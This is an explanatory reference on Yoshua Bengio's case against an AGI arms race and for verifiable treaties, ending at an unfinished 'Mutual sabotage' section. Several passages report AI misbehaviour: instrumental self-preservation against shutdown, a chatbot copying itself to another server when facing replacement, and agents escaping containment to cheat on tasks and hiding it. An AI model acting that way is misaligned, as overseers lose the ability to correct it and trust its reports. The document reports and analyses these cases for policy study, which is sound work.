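# Yoshua Bengio's arguments against an AGI arms race and for international treaties

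## Bengio's change of view in 2023 and the terms of the debate

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, one of the largest academic institutes for deep learning. Deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, is the basis of today's leading AI systems. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for helping to develop it. Since 2023 he has argued that companies and states racing to build human-level AI could all lose, and that only agreements that let the parties check each other's compliance would stop the race.

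Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio leaves out problems that need physical action. He also sets aside whether such a machine would be conscious or would think as people do, because the risk depends on what it can achieve. An AGI race is a competition between companies or states to reach AGI or ASI first, in which each fears the consequences of slowing down.

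Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that acts on goals harmful to humanity, whether or not a person gave it those goals. An AI that obediently designs a weapon for a terrorist therefore counts as rogue. Power concentration means that a person, company or state uses advanced AI to gain power that nobody else can check, which can happen without any fault in the AI.

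### ChatGPT and the shorter estimate

Bengio began working on neural networks in the mid-1980s, and for most of his career he thought human-level AI was far off. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from the summer of 2023, he puts his old estimate at decades to centuries and his new one at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, instead gives 20 to 100 years as the earlier range and 5 to 20 years as a 95% interval for superhuman AI rather than human-level AI.

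That last difference matters less than it seems, because Bengio accepts Hinton's argument that one leads directly to the other. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second. Computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster, which lets many machines learn in parallel and pool the results. A machine built on the principles of human intelligence would have that advantage from the start.

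After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, though, he had concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned noticeably better, probably because of more computing power and more or better training rather than a fundamental change in design. Bengio had also spent over two years developing a way to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, the main ability he thought they still lacked. If both GPT-4 and his own research were narrowing that gap, he had to revise his old estimate. He concedes that no mathematical model of research, technology and politics supports the new one, so it is an expert's judgement and could be wrong in the same way as the old one.

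Bengio admits that he used to avoid the question. He had read *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman machines, and he followed the reasoning but did not let it change how he saw his own work. He writes that he was "looking the other way". Laboratory systems were too incompetent to feel threatening, he felt sure the benefits would arrive long before the dangers, and designing safeguards for machines of an unknown kind seemed futile. In an interview that autumn for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he added that he, like many people, had not wanted to look in uncomfortable places. He explains this partly by psychology, saying that researchers want to believe their work does good and find reasons to keep believing it, and he is wary of the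 same bias in his present views.

### The letter, the statement and the Senate

Bengio took his first public step in March 2023, when he signed an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The letter called for a temporary halt to the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4, to give researchers time to examine the risks and governments time to regulate. Bengio worried that someone could turn a harmless model to malicious ends just by changing an instruction or adding a little training. A program called AutoGPT had already shown how to make a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet by itself.

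In May he and Hinton, along with the heads of leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no policy proposals, which helps explain how people building the technology could sign it.

The policy came on 25 July, before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, identifies four factors that governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match human intentions, how capable it is, and how much its actions can affect. From these he derives three recommendations:

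- Regulation, both national and multilateral, with independent audits and criminal law against developing systems with dangerous capabilities. National regulators would enforce minimum global standards, and trade barriers would press other countries to adopt them.
- Much more research on AI safety and governance, with open publication of the results.
- Research on countermeasures against rogue AI, partly classified, in secure laboratories in several countries under multilateral oversight, a plan he developed further that year.

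In this testimony, Bengio already called for multilateral oversight of the laboratories, partly to limit an AI arms race among governments or corporations. He told the senators that the world needed a treaty and a UN agency akin to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He considered this urgent because he thought human-level AI might arrive within five years, possibly before scientists, regulators and international organisations were ready for it.

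### LeCun's objection and the self-preservation argument

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, publicly disagreed with both the letter and the statement. He and Bengio differ over what a capable machine would do. By Bengio's account, timing does not explain their disagreement, since he told the Senate that LeCun had shortened his estimate too. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and some social species a drive to dominate. AI systems have neither, they argued, because they never went through natural selection, and intelligence supplies only the means to goals that people choose. When the BBC asked LeCun in 2023 whether AI would take over the world, he called the idea "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported.

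The reply is that a machine could resist being switched off without any instinct to do so. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, so a system that plans well may adopt its own survival as a subgoal, even if nobody asked it to. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

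Russell put the argument in its simplest form in a 2019 exchange on social media, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the reward is 1 and the human would switch the robot off with probability *p*, leaving the human alone earns 1 − *p* on average, while pressing the button earns 1 − *c*, where *c* is the robot's penalty for pressing it. Russell's example has no such penalty, so *c* is zero and any chance of being switched off makes pressing the button the better choice.

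LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would leave *c* at zero. Engineers would write safeguards into the objective and add more whenever the machine misbehaved. He also argued that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, that even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power. His point about the coffee is sound, and it shows why the argument he was answering applies mainly to open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market.

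In the exchange over safeguards, LeCun cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks once the harm became apparent, as proof that people can correct a bad objective. Russell drew the opposite lesson, pointing out that a competent company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The episode supports both arguments, but LeCun and Russell disagree about whether designers will always get a second try. Bengio's position in his Senate testimony was in line with Russell's. He warned that for superhuman AI "we may only have a few chances".

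When Bengio moderated in 2019, he was still fairly hopeful. He thought it reasonable to expect a solution to the problem of giving machines the right goals, and suggested that LeCun would settle for a 99.9% chance of success where Russell would not. He also worried that a greedy or careless person might release a dangerous AI and that AI would concentrate power, and both worries later became central to his case. But he wrote that such machines were "not for tomorrow". So what changed in 2023 was mainly his estimate of how soon the dangers might arrive.

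Bengio has since added to the argument. In the 2024 essay, he imagines an AI with a main goal and a safety instruction in ordinary language. All goes well if the AI can easily satisfy both. If they conflict, it searches for an interpretation that satisfies both, much as a company's lawyers search for a profitable reading of the law, and a strong enough search will find one that follows the letter of the instruction but defeats its purpose. An AI could also seize control of the mechanism that rewards it, and it would then have to keep that control, which amounts to a survival goal. Most simply, a few people would like to see independent machine successors to humanity and might build in self-preservation on purpose.

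The case against racing depends most on the premise that operators could lose control of ASI. If they could always switch their systems off, the first to build ASI would gain an enormous advantage, and a state confident of coming first would have a selfish reason to race. Everyone else would still have grounds to object to the concentration of power. Bengio writes of an uncontrolled ASI that "We all lose," so the risk of losing control gives even the winner grounds to object.

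In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Hinton repeats that any agent able to form subgoals will work out that it must survive, a premise critics still dispute. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people sent to fetch a coffee do not start hoarding resources, and that the argument assumes an oddly single-minded intelligence. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thinks that a system can care about survival only if it has something like a living body to maintain, in which case survival is its core goal and not a subgoal.

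The same essay re-examines a much-cited test in which a chatbot facing replacement copied itself to another server. The testers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, had instructed it to achieve its goal "at all cost", which weakens the claim that it showed a spontaneous will to live. The instruction is a much weaker objection to the instrumental argument, which predicts this behaviour from a system with an overriding goal, and people outside a laboratory can give careless instructions too. But the argument does not establish how often systems would behave this way. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained on his site TurnTrout that the 2019 debaters should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that training produces power-seeking.

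### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a summary of the evidence for governments. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned it as a rough counterpart to the scientific assessments that inform climate policy. The first edition appeared in January 2025, an interim update in October 2025 and the second edition in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Its advisory panel has members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China but not the United States, although American academics helped write the text and American companies reviewed it.

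The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or of the governments that supported it, and the panel gave only technical feedback, so citing it as an official endorsement of a treaty would be a mistake. Bengio himself separates his roles as chair and researcher. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he spoke as a researcher when he said that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest.

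The second edition describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as uncertain, and finds that the systems of early 2026 posed no immediate risk of it. Bengio's tone was very different seven months later, when he told the UN Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had recently escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Those incidents are strong evidence that capable agents will break instructions and conceal it. They are weaker evidence for a survival goal, because he described the agents as trying to succeed at their tasks, not to stay switched on.

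Governments facing this prospect have three options. They can try to win the race, on the view that a rival winning it is the greater danger. They can agree to restrain it, which depends on verification, the procedures and technology each party uses to check that the others comply. Or they can deter rivals, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

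## The 2024 security essay and the case against racing

In 2024 the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, published a collection of papers on AI and national security. Bengio's contribution, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), argues directly against an AGI race, but it starts from a forecast that many advocates of racing share. Companies are trying to build AI that can do AI research. Training such a system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and once trained it could do the work of hundreds of thousands of researchers. It might then take between a few months and a few years to get from AGI to ASI. Bengio cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for this estimate, but disagrees with the case Aschenbrenner had made in June that the United States must reach ASI first.

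### Four threats

Bengio divides the dangers into four, because a remedy for one can make another worse:

- Adversaries could use AGI or ASI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In September 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for such weapons, the highest rating at which its own policy allowed a release.
- AI could harm democratic processes. In a study Bengio cites, GPT-4 was substantially more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about the other person, and he expects further training to improve that skill.
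- AI could harm the rule of law. Whoever controls the first ASI might use it to stop everyone else from building one. Modern democracy has depended on the fact that no single person can easily defeat a majority who can communicate and organise, and ASI could change that.
- People could lose control of a rogue AI. It could come from any country, through ideology or through carelessness under the pressure of a military or commercial race.

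Racing to AGI "to land there before adversaries" is a response to the danger from adversaries, but Bengio warns that it could greatly increase the other three dangers. He makes the point in a single sentence, but his descriptions of the threats supply most of the reasons. A developer afraid of coming second has less time for safety. Winning also gives the winner unchecked power, which may tempt a president or chief executive as much as any foreign rival. Bengio mentions a possible self-coup, in which a leader who took office lawfully seizes powers the law does not grant. The link between racing and the threat to democratic processes is the weakest, since persuasive AI would spread with or without a race. Winning also would not fully remove the danger from adversaries, who could still steal or misuse the winner's AI.

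### The case for winning

Aschenbrenner begins with military power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the Gulf War, a coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, using technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects ASI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The leading side might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could fire them.

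Bengio thinks China could compete because it can make adequate chips, builds power stations much faster than the United States and could steal American algorithms from laboratories with weak security. He also thinks a dictatorship with ASI might never fall, because it could rely on obedient machines instead of the soldiers and police that past dictators depended on, who could refuse orders or rebel.

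Aschenbrenner also takes loss of control seriously, which makes his argument harder to dismiss. He argues that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let it stop for six months at a critical moment and still finish first. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a state that cheated by building more gained little. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence decided everything, he argues, cheating would be irresistible. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win, promising non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the technology.

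Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes this as an informal coalition that would scale up AI quickly, deny authoritarian states advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and then offer the benefits of AI to persuade those states to stop competing. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that the strategy was against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics.

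That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a similar idea to Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the project's supplies priority. The commission's definition of AGI included surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to ASI. It also found that the United States already led in most of the main inputs to AI, which makes the need for a crash programme less obvious. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

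Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more recent case for a democratic lead. It estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026. Tighter chip controls, and action against Chinese laboratories that copy American models by training on their outputs, could extend the lead to 12–24 months. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. By Aschenbrenner's measure, however, a lead of several months is closer to the dangerous case than to the safe one. A lead over China also would not reduce competition among American companies, which could use up the time the lead provides.

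### Bengio's answer on China

Bengio addressed the China question in July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's essay and three months before Amodei's. He does not seem to have replied to either by name.

Bengio believes democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and he fears that AGI could help autocrats stay in power or even bring about an autocratic world government. He calls the resulting choice a "tragic dilemma". But the Chinese also fear American AI, which speeds up their own research. A rogue ASI "would not respect any border", so each side has a selfish reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful. Bengio hopes this will lead the two countries to cooperate on safety research, especially where it does not make AI more capable. He also argues that there is enough money for both safety and capabilities, provided the safety work starts early.

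This gives the rivals a common interest but gives neither a reason to slow down first. Bengio worried that if AGI arrived before researchers had found safe enough methods, leaders would fear a rival's supremacy, a danger familiar from centuries of war, more than a loss of control they considered speculative. Later statements suggest he was right. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, DESIblitz reported his complaint that the effort was going into winning the race. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has since written that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting any other nation set the global standard, according to Pekingnology.

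Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply more directly to Aschenbrenner because they begin with his own assumptions. They argue that ASI would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up or interfere. Such rapid improvement would also leave the least time to work out how to control it, and an ASI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. The assumption that makes racing attractive therefore also makes it more dangerous. This argument has less force against Anthropic, which describes a contest with no end point. A country can want a technological lead without expecting ASI to overturn the military balance in months, and Katzke and Futerman accept that this is a different policy.

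### Government control of frontier AI

In his essay, Bengio recommends research on AI whose safety guarantees would still hold at the level of artificial superintelligence, government control of the most advanced AI development, multilateral governance and treaties, and technology to verify compliance. Of these, government control is the hardest to reconcile with his argument against racing.

Bengio notes that private companies control all frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. He wants its development to give more weight to national security and other public goods, alongside financial returns. He thinks regulation might be enough to achieve this. If it is not, he suggests partnerships in which most frontier work takes place under "a secured governmental umbrella", with safe commercial products as spin-offs. He considers nationalisation unlikely in the political climate of 2024.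 He thinks the partnerships would help against all four threats, because governments could protect the most advanced models from theft and impose safeguards.

The commission proposed its Manhattan Project a month later. Its aim differed from Bengio's, but a foreign intelligence service might find it hard to tell the two plans apart, since both would put leading AI work behind government security. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed state would see any project that might disable its deterrent as a threat to its existence. Its spies would steal the research if they could get in, shrinking the lead, and if they could not, the state might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The same incentive underlies MAIM. Katzke and Futerman also point out that Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" gives China and Russia good reason to worry.

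They see only three ways for the leading country to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand the importance of ASI, but then there would be no race. It might hide its progress, but such large data centres make that unlikely. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

A secret project would also concentrate domestic power in a few officials or executives, who would control a system stronger than the rest of the state. Katzke and Futerman warn that this would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Bengio's concern for the rule of law is therefore a reason to oppose a government-led project without strong checks on whoever runs it.

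His defence has to come from the rest of the essay, where he insists that governments must address the threats together. He wants new institutions and treaties to ensure that no person, company or government can abuse ASI. In the version on his website, he adds that multilateral governance could reassure nuclear-armed authoritarian regimes that are afraid of losing the race. But he acknowledges that such changes could take years, and a government could take over its laboratories much sooner. Until treaties were in place, its rivals would see only a national AGI project. Yet a government that does not know what its companies are doing cannot credibly promise that they have stopped. State control could prepare a country for either a race or an agreement, and much depends on how far outsiders can inspect it.

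Amodei has also moved towards government control and limits on state power. In January 2026, The Decoder reported, he argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". In June he called for governments to be able to block models that independent assessors judge too dangerous, according to Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. Such public regulation is less likely than a secret national project to alarm a rival.

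### Two states and a risk of catastrophe

An example, which is this reference's own and uses invented numbers, makes the disagreement more precise. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 5. If only one races, it scores 10 and the other scores −10. If both race, each scores 0 on average. A catastrophe leaves both at −100 and is equally likely whether one state races or both do.

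| First state's choice | Rival's choice | First state's score with no risk | First state's average score with a 10% risk |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hold back | Hold back | 5 | 5 |
| Race | Hold back | 10 | −1 |
| Hold back | Race | −10 | −19 |
| Race | Race | 0 | −10 |

With no risk of catastrophe, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both held back.

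A 10% risk of catastrophe lowers the average payoff of racing alone to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so a state does better to hold back if its rival does. If the rival races, the catastrophe may happen anyway, and racing is still better because it averages −10, while holding back averages −19. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each state would rather hold back but only if it expects the other to do so.

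If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back scores 5*p* − 19(1 − *p*) on average and racing scores −*p* − 10(1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is at least 60%. This threshold falls to 32% if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and rises to 95% if the risk is 5%. If the risk is below about 4.5%, racing is better whatever the rival does.

The two states also have to agree about the risk. Suppose one estimates it at 10% and the other at 2%. The less worried state expects a payoff of 7.8 from racing alone, more than the 5 it would get from mutual restraint, so it will race whatever the other does. If the more worried state knows this, it will race too. Bengio's case against racing therefore depends on both a shared belief in the danger and trust that each side can check.

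A shared belief may be hard to reach. In a survey Bengio cites of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, so roughly half or more gave a lower figure. Bengio would hold back at much lower odds. Fortune quoted him in October 2025 as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of the destruction of democracy, was unacceptable. For a 1% chance to justify holding back in the example, a catastrophe would have to score about −490 instead of −100.

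The example may understate Bengio's case by assuming that a second racer adds no danger. Aschenbrenner himself says close races are the most dangerous. If one racer created a 10% risk and two created more than 19%, holding back would be better even when the rival was racing, so neither side would need to trust the other.

Katzke and Futerman's own example supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of an ASI and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers Chinese supremacy as bad as extinction, it will go ahead, even though it fully accepts the risk to humanity. It would need evidence that the chance of China building ASI was below 10% to change its mind.

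### From public good to Security Council

In a 2025 slide presentation, Bengio argued that AGI should be a global public good, which markets and national competition cannot manage by themselves. Economists use "public good" for something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it, such as clean air. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), an essay for Stanford's Digitalist Papers series, Bengio applied the idea to three risks: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs.

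The new list offers less justification for racing than the old one. In the 2024 list, adversaries' use of AI was a separate threat, and a government could plausibly respond by trying to get ahead of them. Now a rival state's ASI seems to belong under power concentration, along with one's own government's ASI. But with public goods, everyone would prefer that someone else provide them. A state that races while others hold back benefits from their caution and also takes the lead, like the lone racer in the example.

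Bengio presented much the same three risks to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. In 2024 he had described the AGI race as one "where everyone could lose", and he now called it "a race where everyone loses". He told the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" but a result of choices the companies make. The companies had said they would slow down if they could. Bengio replied, "They can," but added that nobody should count on it.

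He therefore proposed rules that would not depend on the companies' goodwill. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy. They would need a licence, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. They would also have to carry liability insurance and report security incidents. He argued that no company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm.

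Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, while the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that work. They wanted slowing down to be possible but did not yet call for it.

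Bengio's speech and the letter conflict less than they first appear to. In the example, a state whose rival is racing makes a sensible choice to race too, but it cannot end the race alone. The same may be true of a company. However, the signatories have an interest in this explanation because it excuses their employers, and a company can do some things without waiting for others. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that laboratories should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. He also signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, which is close to the shared belief that the example requires.

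A national licence of the kind Bengio proposed would apply to every company in the country, so none would fall behind a domestic competitor by complying. It would not bind companies in a rival state, and a government that feared those companies would still want evidence that they faced similar limits.

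## A treaty that can be checked, and the alternative of deterrence by sabotage

In his 2024 essay on arguments against AI safety, Bengio says a treaty can succeed only if the parties share an interest in it and each can verify that the others comply. He accepts that treaties are hard to achieve and does not promise that one on AI would work, but he thinks the danger is great enough to justify trying.

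Countries share an interest in avoiding human extinction, but governments will act on it only if they understand the risk. Bengio therefore values scientific assessments such as the International AI Safety Report. In 2026 he told Transformer that he grew more optimistic about cooperation as the evidence of risk built up. He said that each country wants "the other guy to follow some rules" and that states had managed nuclear risks in the same way.

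Nuclear diplomacy also had failures, and Bengio finds the Baruch Plan of 1946 particularly interesting. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and inspect for violations. The Americans would give up their own bombs once the controls were in place, and no country could veto a decision to punish a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

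A treaty can fail even when it seems to meet both of Bengio's conditions, as this one did, although both countries had an interest in avoiding nuclear war and the plan provided for inspections. The Soviet Union also had to believe that the United States would give up its lead. An AI treaty that froze an American advantage would meet the same suspicion. Elsewhere in the essay, Bengio says that deals work only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. He is discussing a deal between people and an ASI, but he includes deals between countries. If he is right, the time to negotiate is before anyone is close to ASI, whereas Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly winning.

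Verification is harder for AI than for missiles, which need factories and have silos that satellites can photograph. AI is mostly software, which a developer can quickly copy, change and hide. From outside, a data centre running a forbidden training job looks much like one serving a chatbot. In his security essay, Bengio wrote that in 2024 there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty, and that states might not sign such a treaty until there was. In the two-state example, holding back made sense for a state only if it thought its rival was at least 60% likely to do the same, and verification could raise that estimate.

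### Control through chips

The chips used to train the most advanced AI are harder to hide than software. Bengio therefore looks to hardware-enabled governance, meaning mechanisms built into AI chips that show or limit what the chips are used for. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. Governments count the chips as they are made. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the most advanced machines for printing them. The count would have to include Chinese manufacturers too.
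2. Owners register where their chips are, and inspectors check.
3. Each chip keeps a tamper-resistant record of its use, or runs only code approved by an authority that the parties have chosen together. Some phones already work in a similar way, installing only approved apps.
4. The parties update the rules as the technology changes, ideally without replacing the chips.

Bengio concedes that chip controls have two weaknesses. Researchers might cut the computing power needed for training by many orders of magnitude, so that developers no longer needed many chips. Someone might also steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Running or adapting a finished model is cheap and does not require the latest chips, so chip controls achieve little unless laboratories also protect their weights. Bengio proposes layering many safeguards because no single one covers every case.

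### What would bring other countries in

Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, proposed an order for the negotiations. He wrote the statement that August for a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. The United States and China would first agree on standards for managing and monitoring AI risks, and on a process for revising those standards. They would also promise not to use powerful AI for military attacks or to destabilise each other's government or economy. The G7 and other countries would join later, through organisations such as the UN and the OECD.

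Countries without advanced AI matter because computer and biological viruses cross borders. Bengio wanted these countries to pass their own laws and accept international monitoring in return for some of the benefits of AI. In 2024 he went further and wrote that, to attract poorer countries, a treaty must share AI's scientific, technological and economic benefits globally and forbid using AI to dominate others, including economically.

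Bengio described the "simplest form of treaty" to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026. Countries would promise to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. Chips could help verify the first promise, but they could not show whether a country was using AI to dominate others, and economic domination can look a lot like commercial success. A poor country can see whether it receives the benefits, but perhaps only after it has accepted the treaty's limits.

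Bengio has given different answers about who should start a treaty. He told Wiblin that a group of countries could decide together, and the programme's summary adds that they would initially be democracies. In June he told Bloomberg that coordination would probably begin with the United States and China, according to the transcript *AI Scientist Bengio* (2026). Yet in *Yoshua Bengio on AI geopolitics* he objects to a future with "two countries calling the shots". A treaty that began with the two powers could still avoid that future, but only if they gave up some control when the others joined.

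### What states can verify

A year after Bengio's essay on AI safety arguments, the prospects for verification looked better. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify many kinds of agreement, some with existing hardware. If governments made a serious effort, they could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years.

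One scheme from Harack and colleagues would require data centres to install hardware designed only for verification, and the parties to build a separate data centre that they had all checked. That centre would run computations without exposing private data, so a country could show that it was following the rules without handing over its code. The researchers are less hopeful about AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, because detailed regulation there faces severe political obstacles.

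In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox describe a US–China deal under which each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify the results. They estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion. If the world had 10 million advanced chips, the remaining 1% would be 100,000, which is still enough for a large training run. But a country that wanted to cheat would have to bring many of those chips together and power them, which rivals might notice.

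The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about ASI, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover new runs on the scale of models already in use. People could still use existing AI, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

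Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for training by a factor of a hundred, the same cluster could produce in two weeks a model that would otherwise take it four years. This is the first weakness Bengio concedes. To address it, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that would advance frontier AI or undermine verification. These restrictions are harder to check, because people can develop some of the ideas without many chips.

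Bengio would allow development that its developers can show to be safe. Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They would therefore halt progress towards ASI, potentially for decades, until researchers solve this problem. The two positions are closer on ASI itself, because Bengio signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

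The draft would also put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, an arrangement close to the two-power world Bengio fears. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead and might expose secrets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They think the plan must eventually cover every country. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China deal without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

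### Why arms control may not fit

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and the research organisation RAND commissioned the five papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, published in September 2025. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI.

Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost identical and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors with access to a country's AI algorithms and training data could learn a great deal about its armed forces and its most valuable companies, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about the country's other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that AI has the kind of bottleneck Bengio relies on, since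 DeepSeek built competitive models despite American chip controls.

Their objection is strongest against a treaty on military AI, where Harack and colleagues are pessimistic too. A limit on training runs would apply to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. They would still need to know what a data centre was doing, so much depends on whether they could find out without exposing secrets. DeepSeek's success shows that a country can keep advancing when a rival tries to deny it chips. Under a treaty, countries would declare their chips voluntarily, but a country that intended to cheat could get undeclared chips through the same suppliers and methods that had helped it get round export controls.

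Vaynman and Volpe propose instead a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. They take rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the launchers stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Separating military AI would make it easier to monitor, but it would not make AI safer, and a civilian system could also become a rogue AI.

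The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. It also argues that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain by slowing others while it sped up. Verification could expose such cheating, but it would not remove the opposite suspicion, which the Soviet Union had in 1946, that the leading country wants a treaty to stay ahead.

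### Mutual sabotage

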